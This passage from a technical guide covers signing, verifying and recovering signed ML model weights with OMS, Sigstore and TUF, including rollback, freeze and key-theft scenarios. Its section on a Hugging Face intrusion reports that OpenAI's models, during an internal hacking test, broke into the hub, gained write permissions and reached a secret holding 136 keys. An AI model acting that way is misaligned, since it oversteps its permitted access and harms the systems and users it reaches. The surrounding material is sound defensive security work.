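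The measured figures are for models much smaller than a terabyte. In early tests, Sigstore signed the 14-gigabyte Falcon-7B in 2.1 seconds and verified it in 1.8. A model of just 8 kilobytes took 1 second to sign and 0.6 to verify, so much of the time for Falcon-7B is fixed overhead. Without that overhead, the processing rate is roughly 12 GB per second. A terabyte would take about 85 seconds at that rate, but probably longer in practice, because it usually has to be read from disk or over the network, while 14 gigabytes fit easily in a server's memory, where reading is faster. Operators of very large models should measure their own systems before deciding how often to verify.

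### Choosing how to sign

OMS leaves the choice of signing method to the publisher. The format of the manifest is the same in every case.

| Method | What the client needs beforehand | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The public key | Works offline and needs no other service | Carries no name or expiry date; every client needs the new key after a change |
| Company certificate | The company's root certificate | Fits an existing certificate authority; signing keys can change under the same root | The company must guard a long-lived key and tell clients about withdrawn certificates |
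| Hardware key through PKCS#11 | The public key or root certificate | An intruder can't easily copy the key off the device | Needs a device and driver wherever signing happens |
| Keyless | The signer's identity and login provider | No long-lived key to guard; a log records each signing | Needs a network connection and a working login provider; the public log reveals who signed and when |

PKCS#11 is a standard interface to devices that hold keys, from USB security keys to the hardware modules in data centres. The library added support for it in version 1.1.0. The device must hold an elliptic-curve key of one of three standard types, and the client checks the signature as it would one from an ordinary key. An intruder may still get files signed without copying the key.

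Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes keyless signing, which records the short-lived certificate and the signature in the transparency log. Clients can use the log entry to verify the model years after the certificate expires. People can sign with Google, GitHub or Microsoft accounts, and automated jobs can sign under their own identities on GitHub Actions, GitLab, Google Cloud and Buildkite.

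Maruseac recommends keyless signing and told OpenSSF's podcast in July 2026 that the project keeps the older methods because many organisations have not adopted Sigstore. This advice seems right for a publisher on a public hub, which can't send a new key to clients it doesn't know and benefits from a public record of signatures made in its name. A company whose serving machines have no internet access may be better off with its own certificate, ideally with the key stored in hardware. It can also run a private Sigstore service, which keeps the names of unreleased projects out of the public log but leaves fewer outsiders watching for misuse.

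Sigstore's log makes each signature public, but it does not ensure that every user receives the same model. Weights 6 and weights 7 both have genuine entries in the log, so a hub can send one to some users and the other to the rest. Google (2025) therefore goes too far in arguing that the log rules out such "split-view" attacks and that every user would get the same model.

Who vouches for the login also matters. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's model hub, in which the hub signs each model during upload under the uploader's Kaggle account. Publishers don't have to do anything, which should help adoption. But the hub controls both the accounts and the signing, so an attacker who took over the hub could sign an altered model in the uploader's name. A publisher who wants protection from the hub should sign under an identity the hub doesn't control.

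### Where verification goes wrong

Most failures come from how clients check signatures, and an auditor can find many of them by trying to get a bad copy past the check on a test machine.

One way to get past signature verification is to add files to the release. NVIDIA uses OMS for agent skills, which are folders of instructions for AI agents, and its *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains the checks. NVIDIA wants strict verification to fail if anyone has added an unsigned file, because users should know that their folder differs from the release. However, Sigstore's *Releases* lists an option, new in version 1.1.0, that ignores unsigned files. The option is convenient because download tools often leave their own files in the folder, but the runtime doesn't distinguish signed files from unsigned ones. If an attacker adds a second chat template where the runtime looks first, every signed file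 passes and the client uses the unsigned template. An auditor can search the deployment scripts for this option, compare a serving machine's folder with the manifest, and add a stray file to a test copy to see whether the check fails. CoSAI suggests that hubs could reject uploads containing files missing from the manifest.

A publisher can also leave files unprotected by ignoring their paths when signing. The library skips Git's own files by default, and a publisher can tell it to skip others. Skipping a readme is usually harmless, but skipping the tokenizer's configuration lets a distributor change how text reaches the model. Since version 1.1.0, the signature has recorded which files the publisher ignored, and clients can skip the same ones automatically. A distributor can't add to that list without invalidating the signature, but a publisher's mistake can spread to every client without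 a warning. The auditor should decode the payload and read the list, along with any paths that the client's own scripts skip. A more thorough test is to change one byte in each file of a test copy, one file at a time, and verify after each change; if verification still succeeds, the signature doesn't protect that file.

A client can accept a valid signature from the **wrong identity** if it gets the expected identity from the same place as the model. A script might copy the signer's name from the bundle or read it from the model's page, and an attacker could then sign with any account and pass the check. NVIDIA's instructions for skills have users download the root certificate from NVIDIA's public skills repository. Anyone who took over that repository could replace both a skill and the certificate, so a client should save the certificate beforehand and treat a change as suspicious. Rules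 for automated signers can also be too broad. An identity on GitHub Actions includes the project, workflow file and branch, and a rule that accepts any project in the company would accept a signature from someone's experimental project. An auditor can test for these problems by re-signing a test copy with a personal account, or from an unrelated company project, and confirming that the client refuses it. The auditor should also ask where the expected identity is stored and who can edit it.

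Clients may also skip signature verification. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but its *Model Signature Verification* explains that NIM, its packaged runtime, automatically verifies only checksums, so users have to verify signatures in a separate step. An attacker who replaces the files may be able to replace the checksums too. A distributor can also delete a detached signature, which defeats verification in any client that accepts unsigned models.

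A client may run the check but not act on the result. Until version 1.0.1, a bug made the library's command-line tool report success after a failed verification, including in the exit code that scripts rely on. An automated pipeline that used the tool would have accepted altered models and logged a pass. An auditor could find such a fault by corrupting a file in one copy of a model, deleting the signature from another, and checking whether either copy loads. Comparing the number of model loads with the number of recorded verifications shows whether some machines skip the check.

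Operators can make signature checks harder to skip by building them into the platform. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that validates model signatures on Kubernetes clusters. Maruseac said on the podcast that frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX might in future verify a model before loading it and stop if the check fails.

**Verifying long before loading** leaves time for someone to change the files. A company might check weights 7 when it downloads them in March and then load them from a shared disk until June. Anyone who can write to that disk could replace them in the meantime. Maruseac accepts an early check if the files then go into storage that nobody can alter. Otherwise the client should verify just before each load, which requires reading the model again. In the illustrative case of sixteen workers and fast storage, this would add about 49 seconds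 to every start of Kimi K3. Even then, an attacker could swap a file between the check and the load unless the files are read-only for that period. The auditor can compare the time of the last verification with the time each server started, and list the accounts that could write to the storage in between. The auditor can also alter a test copy after its check to see whether the server still loads it.

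### The planned second version

An OMS signature file currently holds one statement about one model. Each further attestation needs its own file, and Maruseac expects long chains of conversions to produce tens of files alongside a few weight files. The working group therefore plans a second version of OMS that keeps all the attestations together. The group also wants OMS to cover datasets and the instruction files that AI agents use. This should need few changes because the library already treats a model as a folder of files.

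The initial proposal is to use a text file with one signed statement per line. *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, by project contributor ralphbean, describes how such a file passes from one organisation to the next. The publisher writes the first lines, covering the signature, the build record and the list of components. The hub adds a line when it receives the model, a company's security team adds its approval, and a quality team adds test results. Before production, the serving system checks that the lines from the security and quality teams are present and correctly signed. Every line refers to the model's root digest, so nobody can move a good test result to a different model.

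Anyone who handles the file can delete a line without invalidating the remaining signatures. Maruseac raised this problem himself, along with the risk that some tools won't support every kind of statement. As of July 2026, the group had not settled on a format.

The model's signature could also cover the file of attestations. ralphbean, in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, argues against this because adding a line later would invalidate the signature. A company that removed one upstream line would also have to drop the publisher's signature. ralphbean prefers that each client specify which attestations it requires and from whom. For example, a client that requires a test result from the quality team would reject the model if someone had deleted that result.

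This works well for good news, but not for a line reporting that a scan found a backdoor, because a client can't require a warning that it doesn't know exists. If an attacker deletes the warning, the file still meets every requirement. To prevent this, the client could require a signed statement that no problem is known, but it would also have to check that the statement is recent.

Old signatures will need to keep working whatever format the group chooses. Some early adopters had used a test format in production before version 1.0, and the stable release could not verify their signatures. Version 1.0.1 restored support by reproducing the old behaviour, including its bugs.

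## Protecting signing keys and recovering when one is stolen

A client can verify the signature on "weights 8" but not who used the key to make it. The client will accept a malicious file whether an attacker copied the key, took over the signing server or added the file to the queue of releases waiting for a signature. Samuel and colleagues therefore count all three as key compromise.

An intruder who used the signing key without obtaining a copy can't sign anything more once the publisher shuts them out, so the publisher has a fixed number of bad signatures to find. A thief with a copy can keep producing signatures that will be accepted by any client that still trusts the key.

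### Fedora and Red Hat in 2008

In August 2008, intruders reached the package-signing systems of the related Linux distributions Fedora and Red Hat. Frields (2009), in *An update on the Fedora August 2008 intrusion*, traced the Fedora case to an administrator's login key, which the intruder had copied from a computer outside the project and which had no passphrase. The intruder installed altered versions of two programs that could capture the passphrase for Fedora's signing key the next time someone signed a package. Nineteen minutes after the second program was installed, a routine scheduled job failed and alerted the administrators. Nobody had signed a package in the meantime, so Frields concluded that the intruder never got the passphrase, but Fedora still replaced the key.

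At Red Hat, the intruder did get malicious OpenSSH packages signed. In its advisory, *Critical* (2008), Red Hat said it was confident that its official download channel was clean, which left only people who got packages elsewhere at risk. Red Hat's *CVE-2008-3844* (2008) records that, as of 27 August, nobody knew of any malicious copies in circulation.

Red Hat's remedy was a script, published in *OpenSSH blacklist script* (2008), that compared installed packages with a list of the bad ones. Customers had to hear about it, download it and run it themselves. The list would have been little use if the key itself had leaked, because the intruder could then have signed new packages that weren't on it.

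### Limiting what one key can do

A publisher can give different responsibilities to different keys, as TUF does with its own four roles. For the invented release, one key could sign weights, another adapters and a third the runtime. A fourth could sign frequent statements of which release is current, and a root key could sign only the list of what each key may sign. Someone who stole the adapter key could then sign a false adapter 4 but not false weights 8. Someone who stole the fourth key could keep clients on an old release but not make them accept a new file.

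Samuel and colleagues judge a key's risk by multiplying the chance of theft by the damage a thief could do. A key that an automated job uses every hour has to be on a connected machine, where theft is more likely, so it should have little power. The root key has the most power, so it should be **offline**, on a device that no network can reach, where even an intruder who controls all the publisher's servers can't use it to appoint new signers. Its holders take it out only to change the list of other keys.

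Storing signing keys in hardware makes recovery easier because misuse ends when the publisher cuts off access, but it did not prevent the misuse at Red Hat.

Short-lived certificates make a stolen key useless within minutes. Samuel and colleagues call this implicit revocation, because trust expires unless someone renews it. But a thief who also has the login used to obtain the certificate can request another one, and a signature made with the stolen key before the certificate expires remains valid afterward.

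Dividing responsibilities helps only if the publisher stores the keys separately. Samuel and colleagues warn that small organisations with too many keys to manage tend to store them together, which makes them no safer than a single key. They also recommend generating keys with different software, since a flaw in one program could make every key it produced easy to guess.

### Requiring several signatures

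In a threshold scheme, clients accept a file only if at least t out of n named keys have signed it. Suppose each key has a 2% chance of theft in a given year, and the thefts are independent. A publisher with a single key then loses control of signing in 2% of years. With two of three, a thief needs exactly two keys, which can happen in three ways, or all three:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.001184, or about 0.12%

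This is about a seventeenth of the risk with one key. For three of five, the figure is about 0.008%.

Samuel and colleagues suggest that even small projects can manage a two-of-two scheme, which lowers the risk of theft further, to 0.04%. However, losing either key then stops all releases. If each key also has a 2% yearly chance of being lost, releases would stop in about 4% of years under a two-of-two scheme but only 0.12% under a two-of-three scheme, so two-of-three is probably the better starting point.

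These yearly figures assume that stolen keys don't accumulate. If a publisher keeps the same three keys for five years, each has a 9.6% chance of being stolen, and the chance that a thief ends up with two working keys is about 2.6%. Replacing all three every year lowers that chance to about 0.6%, even if the publisher never notices a theft.

The weakest assumption is that the keys are independent. Suppose one administrator manages the laptops of all three key holders, and there is a 1% yearly chance that an attacker takes over that administrator's account. The total risk rises to about 1.1%, more than nine times the figure for independent keys. Buying a fourth and fifth key would hardly change that risk. To reduce it, the publisher would have to put the key holders under different administrators.

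A shared build system is worse still, because an attacker who controls it doesn't need to steal any keys. If three people approve whatever digest the release script shows them, an attacker who controls the script can get three genuine signatures on a malicious file. The signers can't catch this by examining the weights. At least one of them should compare the digest the script shows with one the training job recorded on a machine the release team can't change.

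An ordinary threshold also doesn't guarantee that the signers check different things. In *Artemis*, Moore, Kuppusamy and Cappos (2023) point out that TUF's thresholds work only among people who hold the same role. They propose letting clients require agreement between roles, such as a developer and a security scanner, or between separate repositories. This could also stop a dishonest signer. In 2022 the maintainer of node-ipc, a popular JavaScript package, deliberately published malicious versions as a protest, which protection against key theft could not have prevented. A company could get a similar effect with OMS by requiring two signature files for each model, one from the research team and one from the security team.

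### What keyless signing leaves exposed

Keyless signing replaces the publisher's long-lived key with a login and several outside services. Sigstore's *Threat Model* examines what an attacker could do with each of them. Sigstore runs a certificate authority, which issues short-lived certificates, and two logs, one for certificates and one for signatures. Clients learn which services to trust from a root. People in different organisations hold the root's five keys offline, and three of the five must sign any change to it.

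| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | How someone could notice | How to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| One login | Sign anything clients accept from that login | The owner finds unfamiliar log entries | Through the login provider, if it has a procedure |
| A login provider | Sign as any account it vouches for | Account owners find unfamiliar entries | Clients stop trusting the provider |
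| Certificate authority | Issue certificates in anyone's name | Owners find unfamiliar certificates in the log | Root holders withdraw trust in the authority |
| Certificate log | Hide certificates, show users different histories or block new certificates | Monitors compare their copies of the log | Root holders replace the log |
| Signature log | Make expired certificates look valid, or deny that genuine signatures exist | Monitors compare their copies of the log | Root holders replace the log, but its history is hard to restore |
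| Root | Impersonate every service | Monitors may notice | None, unless the administrators regain control of the root |

A stolen login is the most likely of these threats for a model publisher, and Sigstore relies on others to prevent it. Sigstore recommends a second login factor, such as a hardware key, but the login standard it uses gives it no way to check whether an account has one. A company therefore has to enforce the second factor itself for every account that can sign weights.

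Keyless signing depends on the signature log recording accurate times. Control of the log isn't enough to create a signature, but an attacker who also has an old short-lived key can make that key usable again by changing the recorded time.

A log exposes a stolen login only if the publisher checks the log. If the publisher checks once a month, clients may accept a false "weights 8" for up to a month before anyone notices. If the publisher never checks, the log will only help investigators after the attack.

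Sigstore's free monitoring tool looks for identities in only one type of signature entry, the default for Sigstore's general signing tool. OMS signs an envelope rather than a plain file, which probably produces a different type, so a publisher should sign a harmless test model and check whether an alert arrives. The monitoring tool also matches identities exactly, so if clients accept any automated job in the company but the monitor lists only the official release job, a signature from an experimental project will pass verification without triggering an alert. Monitoring the certificate log as well would catch unexpected certificates, whatever kind of file they signed.

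### The Hugging Face intrusion

Publishers who rely on a hub's accounts and signing also depend on how well the hub withstands an intrusion. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an intruder in July reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services used. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted apps. It replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines, and advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. OpenAI (2026) then disclosed that its models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking ability.

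*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which covers Hugging Face's later findings, reports that the agents reached some source-code repositories, gained write permissions and accessed a stored secret containing 136 keys. The company found no unauthorised code change, container image or package that had shipped.

Hugging Face reported that its own container images and packages were "verified clean", but said only that it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. The outcome seems to have been good, but users have to rely on the hub's report unless they have an independent way to check the files, such as a publisher's signature made under an identity outside the hub. Signatures of this kind would also limit the harm from a stolen access token, because the thief could upload files in the publisher's name but could not sign them.

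### Certificates that OpenAI replaced

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI twice replaced the certificate it uses to sign macOS applications such as ChatGPT and Codex. No AI company appears to have announced replacing a key that signs model weights.

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes the first case. On 31 March, an automated job involved in signing OpenAI's applications downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used software library. The job had access to the signing certificate. OpenAI concluded from the timing that the malware probably hadn't stolen the certificate, but treated it as compromised. The job had requested the library by a movable tag rather than an exact commit. Hinds and Kammel found the same weakness in most projects that load models from Hugging Face.

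Five weeks after announcing this, OpenAI disclosed a second case in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). Malware on two employees' computers had reached source-code repositories that contained signing certificates for several platforms. OpenAI re-signed its applications for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. It had begun to introduce stricter controls after the first incident, but the two computers didn't have them yet. One employee's access could reach certificates for several platforms, which removed much of the benefit of having separate ones.

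In both cases, OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, and it waited about four weeks before fully revoking the old macOS one. It could wait because macOS also checks for notarization, a separate approval from Apple. OpenAI had arranged for new notarizations under the old certificate to stop, so macOS would by default block a fake application signed with it. Model publishers usually have no equivalent second check, so a stolen key would remain fully usable during such a delay.

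### A recovery procedure

1. Stop signing. The publisher disconnects the signing system, disables the logins and automated jobs that can use it, and saves a copy of the affected machines before cleaning them. Fedora cut off the compromised host about six hours after administrators noticed the first signs, and kept a running copy for investigators. It later closed its package build system for about five days.

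2. Establish which releases are suspect. The publisher works out the earliest time the attacker could have signed something, lists every signature since then, and compares the list with a separate record of what staff meant to release. A log or a signing device that keeps records can supply the list. If a thief has copied a bare key, no complete list exists. The publisher should also check the content of genuine releases, since the attacker may have changed files before staff signed them. For weights, this means comparing digests with those from the end of training. If nobody recorded any, the publisher may have to go back to a checkpoint from before the intrusion.

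3. Revoke the old key. The root holders sign a statement that clients should no longer trust it. Sigstore's root can also record when the compromise happened, so that clients still accept earlier signatures. This requires a date from someone other than the signer, because a thief with a bare key can write any date into a signature. Without trustworthy dates, revocation invalidates the good releases along with the bad ones. heise's *Alleged malware* describes this effect on Macs, where the system flagged old but genuine OpenAI applications as malware after the revocation. In keyless signing there may be no key left to revoke, so clients need to block particular digests, or reject what the stolen login signed after a certain time.

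4. Issue new keys through the root. The publisher creates them on clean machines, and the root holders sign a new list that includes them. The same list can leave out the stolen keys, which combines this step with the previous one and avoids a period with no valid signer. Fedora had no such root. It delivered its new key in a package signed with the old one, and a thief with the old key could have delivered a false key in the same way. If an attacker has enough root keys to meet the threshold, the publisher needs another channel that clients already trust, such as engineers visiting the machines.

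5. Re-sign the good releases. OMS signatures are separate files, so clients can keep the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 they already have and download only a new signature. OpenAI's users had to install new versions of the applications. The publisher should re-sign only the releases that clients still need, because a fresh signature on a flawed old release would help someone attempt a rollback.

6. Tell clients. The notice should give the digests of suspect files, the new key or identity and the date on which the old one stops working. It should also tell clients what to do if they have already loaded a suspect file. Reloading good weights may be enough if the file contained only weights, but a malicious runtime could have changed anything on the machine, which then needs rebuilding. Fedora's first public notice came 43 hours after its administrators had established that the tampering was malicious.

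A company that controls its own serving machines can rehearse all six steps with a test key. The most useful measurement is probably the time from the decision to revoke the key until every machine rejects files signed with it.

### What a publisher cannot recall

Revocation has no effect on a client that never checks for it. If an engineer copied the publisher's public key into a deployment script, that script will keep accepting whatever the thief signs. On a public hub, the publisher doesn't know who the engineer is and can't send a warning.

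A client that checks for revocations can still miss one, because an attacker who controls the distributor can withhold it and keep sending the old list of trusted keys. This is a freeze attack on the keys themselves. TUF therefore makes the list expire unless the publisher renews it. If the list is valid for 30 days, a client that receives no new one stops accepting files within 30 days, provided the attacker can't also set back its clock. The same rule would stop an isolated machine from accepting good files unless someone regularly brings it a new list.

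Expiry doesn't remove files that a client has already accepted. A server that verified the false weights only at download can keep loading them from its own disk. Volunteers may also have made quantized copies before the warning. Those copies contain different bytes, so their digests won't match any on the publisher's list of suspect files.

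## Stopping clients from accepting old or frozen versions

Suppose a publisher signed version 6 of its weights in March and version 7 in June. In December, a new client asks a malicious hub for the latest version. The hub can send version 6, because its signature still passes every check.

CoSAI states that signing eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, and that holds here because the hub altered nothing. But CoSAI then concludes that distributors "cannot harm the trust relationship" between publisher and client, which is wrong. Clients trust publishers partly to fix weaknesses, and a hub that withholds weights 7 prevents the fix from reaching them. The signed claims that CoSAI proposes could include "weights 7 is the current release", but this claim would need an expiry date because it would become false when weights 8 came out.

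### What a log's timestamp adds

A log entry shows when the publisher signed a release, so the client in the example can determine that its weights are nine months old, but not whether anything has replaced them. Some models are still the newest of their line after two years, and others are out of date within a week. A rule that rejects signatures older than 90 days would therefore block many current models unless publishers kept re-signing them.

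A client could also search the log for later signatures by the same publisher, but those it finds might belong to another model, an experiment or a re-signed copy of an old release. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes the benefit of a log narrowly: a user who downloads a given version sees the same model "at that version" as everyone else. This helps a client that already knows it wants version 7 of the weights, but not one that asks for the latest.

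Transparency.dev describes a proposal from Google in which a developer signs a time-limited endorsement of a file and records the signature in Sigstore's public log. If the developer stops renewing its endorsement of weights 6, clients will eventually reject weights 6, but until the last endorsement expires they may accept either weights 6 or the newer version.

### TUF's four roles

TUF checks whether files are genuine separately from whether they are current. Each of its four roles signs a small metadata file that has a version number and an expiry date.

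| Role | What its file contains | Where the keys are | What a thief with only this role's keys could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys trusted for every role | Offline | Appoint new keys to every role, and so do anything |
| Targets | The length and digest of each file that clients may install | Offline | Nothing immediately, since the snapshot and timestamp must match |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline, or in an automated job | Nothing immediately, since the timestamp must match |
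| Timestamp | The current snapshot's version number, usually with its digest | Online | Freeze clients until another file expires |

The last column follows the analysis by Samuel and colleagues, who called the snapshot role the "release" role. To get a malicious file installed without the root keys, a thief needs the keys of all three other roles. Some publishers automate both the snapshot and timestamp roles on one server, so an intruder on that server would need only the targets keys in addition.

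The files that clients install can be of any kind, so a model publisher doesn't have to pass terabytes of weights through TUF. It can list the OMS signature file for the current release, which is a few kilobytes, and let the OMS check cover the weights. For the invented release, the chain might look like this:

```
timestamp   version 5200   expires Wednesday 09:00
   current snapshot: version 41
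snapshot    version 41     expires in 30 days
   current targets file: version 15
targets     version 15     expires in 90 days
   release-7/model.sig     sha256 3fa8...   19,840 bytes
```

Checking for updates uses little bandwidth because a client usually needs only the timestamp file, which is about a kilobyte. If ten thousand servers each check every hour, they download about 240 megabytes a day in total.

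### The client's checks, in order

TUF's specification sets out the procedure. At each step the client stops and reports the problem if a check fails.

1. Note the time. The client uses this one reading for every expiry check, so a file that is valid at the start can't expire halfway through.

2. Update the root. The client starts with a root file that came with its software. If that is version 4, it tries to download version 5, then 6, until there are no more. Each new root needs enough signatures from the keys in the previous root and enough from its own, and its number must be exactly one higher. Intermediate roots may have expired, but the last one must not have. If the timestamp or snapshot keys have changed, the client deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files.

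3. Update the timestamp. The client checks the signature, then compares the version number with the one it has stored. A lower number suggests a rollback. The new timestamp also can't point to an older snapshot than the stored one did. The client then checks the expiry date and saves the file.

4. Update the snapshot. Its version number must match the one in the timestamp, as must its digest if the timestamp gives one. The client checks the signature, and makes sure that no targets file has a lower version number than before and that none has disappeared from the list. It then checks the expiry date.

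5. Update the targets file. The client compares it with the snapshot in the same way and checks its signature and expiry date.

6. Download the file itself. The client stops at the listed length, which prevents an endless data attack, and compares the digest.

The client also sets a size limit for the root and timestamp files, because it can't know their lengths in advance.

### A worked example

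A client has seen snapshot 41, which leads to version 7 of the weights. A malicious distributor has kept every file the publisher ever signed and wants the client to go back to snapshot 39, which leads to version 6.

To pass off snapshot 39 as current, the distributor could send timestamp 5000, which points to it. The client has already stored timestamp 5200, so it rejects the lower number. The distributor could instead send the current timestamp with snapshot 39, but the client would reject the snapshot because that timestamp points to snapshot 41. With a stolen timestamp key, the distributor could sign a timestamp 5201 that points to snapshot 39, but the client would reject that too because it has a record that the previous timestamp pointed to snapshot 41.

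Now suppose the distributor tries a freeze. The publisher signs a new timestamp every hour, each valid for 24 hours. At 09:30 on Tuesday, the publisher releases snapshot 42, which contains an urgent runtime fix. The distributor hides the fix by replaying timestamp 5200, signed at 09:00. It can't use a later timestamp, because they all point to snapshot 42. Timestamp 5200 expires at 09:00 on Wednesday, and the client detects the problem at its next check. A freeze can therefore go undetected for at most roughly the lifetime of a timestamp plus the time between checks. If a server checks only at startup and then runs for two months, it may not detect the freeze until it restarts.

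Under the specification, the client stops without an error if the new timestamp has the same version number as the stored one, since this normally means that nothing has changed. This step comes before the expiry check, so a client that follows the order literally could receive timestamp 5200 every day for a year and report each time that it is up to date. The specification separately forbids clients to trust an expired file, so the client should check the stored timestamp's expiry date before it reports success.

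A new client has no stored version numbers to compare, so expiry is its only protection. With hourly signing and a 24-hour lifetime, 24 genuine timestamps are valid at any moment, and the distributor can send any of them. The new client might get a release that the publisher replaced within the past 24 hours. It will reject timestamp 5000, which led to weights 6, because that timestamp expired about a week ago.

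In the KServe setup that Kliukovkin described, every server starts with an empty disk, so like any new client, it has no record of earlier snapshots. A company can provide that record by storing the highest snapshot number seen anywhere in the cluster and passing it to each server at start-up. The stored number needs protection from anyone who controls the model files, or an attacker could replace the model and lower the number together.

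### Going back on purpose

Operators sometimes need an older model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists model rollback among the procedures that organisations should write down before an incident, and notes that a fix may also involve changing adapters, prompts or tool permissions.

TUF allows a publisher to return to old weights because its version numbers apply to the signed metadata rather than to the model. Suppose the publisher releases weights 8 under targets version 16 and snapshot 43, and users find that the model leaks private data from its prompts. The publisher signs targets version 17, which lists the files of weights 7 again, followed by snapshot 44 and a new timestamp. Clients accept the older weights because the metadata version numbers have all increased. A distributor can't do this without the publisher's keys. Clients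 that still have weights 7 on disk need to download only a few small metadata files.

The software that loads the model has to follow the signed decision too. The Google serving system described by Olston and colleagues loads the folder with the highest number by default, so it would keep running weights 8 after the change. The operator would have to configure it to load version 7, or copy weights 7 into a folder numbered 9.

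A publisher can also list several releases at once and let operators choose, for example while customers compare weights 7 and 8. If the publisher later finds a backdoor in weights 7, it removes that entry from the next targets file. Clients that check the file before each load will then refuse to run weights 7, but clients that check only before downloading will keep using the copy they have.

### Recovering from a fast-forward attack

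A thief with the timestamp and snapshot keys can sign a timestamp and a snapshot both numbered 999,999,999. Clients store these numbers and then reject the publisher's genuine snapshot 45 as a rollback. The publisher might recover once by using a higher number, but the thief can go higher still, and some software limits how large a number it can store.

To recover, the root holders sign a new root file with fresh timestamp and snapshot keys. When a client sees in the root step that those keys have changed, it deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot, along with the inflated numbers, and accepts snapshot 45. The client briefly has no stored numbers to compare against, like a new client, but a distributor can't replay any timestamp or snapshot signed with the old keys because the client no longer trusts them. The thief can't inflate the root's number in the same way, since each root must be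 numbered exactly one higher than the last.

Recovery depends on a root key that the thief doesn't have. A company that protects its models only with a version number in a database, and has no such key, would have to reset every machine by hand.

### How long files should stay valid

Metadata with a short lifetime lets clients detect a freeze sooner but leaves less time to repair a broken signing system. The values below would be reasonable for a company that serves its own models and gets new runtimes about once a month. They follow the reasoning of Samuel and colleagues, who recommend a short lifetime for the timestamp file, lifetimes close to the usual gap between releases for the snapshot and targets files, and possibly several years for the root file.

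| File | Lifetime | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | 1 to 3 days, signed hourly | How long a freeze may go unnoticed |
| Snapshot | 30 days | How long a thief with the timestamp key could prolong a freeze |
| Targets | 90 days | How often people can bring out the offline keys |
| Root | A year or more | How long a client may be switched off and still recover |

If mirrors copy the publisher's files once a day, a timestamp has to stay valid for at least one to two days, or clients will receive expired timestamps from honest mirrors.

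Frequent signing gives staff more time to respond to a failure. If the publisher signs a 24-hour timestamp every eight hours, staff have 16 hours between the first failed signing and the moment clients start to report errors. With hourly signing they have 23. Neither is enough for a team that goes home at 18:00 on Friday and returns at 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours later. Such a team should choose a lifetime of three days and accept that a freeze could last that long.

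Expiry also depends on the client's clock. An attacker who can set the clock back to Tuesday morning makes Tuesday's timestamp valid again, and an insecure connection to a time server makes this possible. A client can limit the damage by recording the latest time it has seen and raising an alarm if the clock goes backwards. A new client has no recorded time, so an image built for new servers should include its build date.

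**Air-gapped sites**, which have no connection to outside networks, can't fetch a timestamp every day, so someone has to carry the files in, perhaps once a month. Such a site can run its own repository with its own root. This is better than asking the publisher for timestamps that last 35 days, which would weaken the protection of every connected client that accepted them. After each delivery, staff check the publisher's files on a connected machine, and the site signs a local timestamp with a key kept inside it. Machines inside can then detect a freeze by the local file server within a day. They remain up to a month behind the publisher, and they rely on the courier and the staff who checked the files to bring the newest release.

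### Is it worth the trouble?

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls regular timestamps by far the most controversial part of TUF and says they address "a pretty narrow threat model". It points out that they replace one risk with others. If the publisher's system fails for a week, every user gets warnings or a broken program. An attacker who can't trick a client into running old software can still cut it off from updates until its timestamp expires. The implementer then has to choose between stopping the software, which is drastic, and showing a warning, which users tend to ignore. The essay recommends timestamps for critical systems that already have staff on call at all hours, but not for a lone developer signing from a small computer under a desk, and it considers most open-source projects closer to the lone developer.

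This is good advice for individual publishers on a hub. Most upload a model and move on, and nobody should expect them to sign something every day for years. But the work falls on whoever runs the repository, and a large hub or a company's model-serving team already has people on call. The hub could sign the timestamps for all its publishers.

The essay also treats rollback and freeze attacks as one problem, although they need different defences. A client that remembers the highest version number it has seen can reject a rollback without any expiry dates. This takes the publisher almost no work and can't cause an outage if a signing job fails. A small project could reasonably use version numbers without expiry dates, though its new clients would then have no protection.

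The threat is narrower for some files than for others. A missed fix usually matters more for a runtime than for weights, so a company should probably start with its runtime containers.

TUF lets each application decide what to do when a file expires. A model server should usually keep running what it has, refuse to install anything else and alert its operators. The model it is serving is no worse than it was before the file expired, and shutting down would let an attacker cause an outage by blocking a one-kilobyte file. Servers that start while the file is expired are harder to handle. One option is to let them load the cluster's last verified release for a fixed period, such as three days, with an alert for every load.

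### Minimum versions and hardware counters

A **minimum-version floor** is a rule that clients must never run anything below a certain version. It protects new clients, which have no record of earlier versions, and it keeps working after a timestamp expires. For example, if runtime 11 has a flaw that lets a prompt take over the machine, the publisher can set the floor at runtime 12, and clients will refuse runtime 11 even if they have no other information. Publishers can put the floor in the extra data that TUF lets them attach to each file in the targets list. Building it into the image for new servers is safer, because a distributor can't withhold a floor that the server already has.

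Floors suit runtimes better than weights. Raising the floor with every release would rule out the legitimate rollbacks described above. For weights, the publisher should raise it only when a release is too dangerous to run again. If version 6 of the weights contained a backdoor, the publisher would raise the floor to 7, and operators could still roll back from 8 to 7.

Stored version numbers and floors fail if the attacker controls the client's disk. An insider could restore last month's backup, and the client's record would then show snapshot 39 as the newest it had seen. Encrypting the record doesn't prevent this. *MammothDP* describes how a protected program inside a processor seals its data with a key that no other program can obtain, then stores it on an untrusted server. The server's owner can't read or change the sealed data but can return an older copy, which will still unseal correctly,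 just as an old signed model still passes its signature check.

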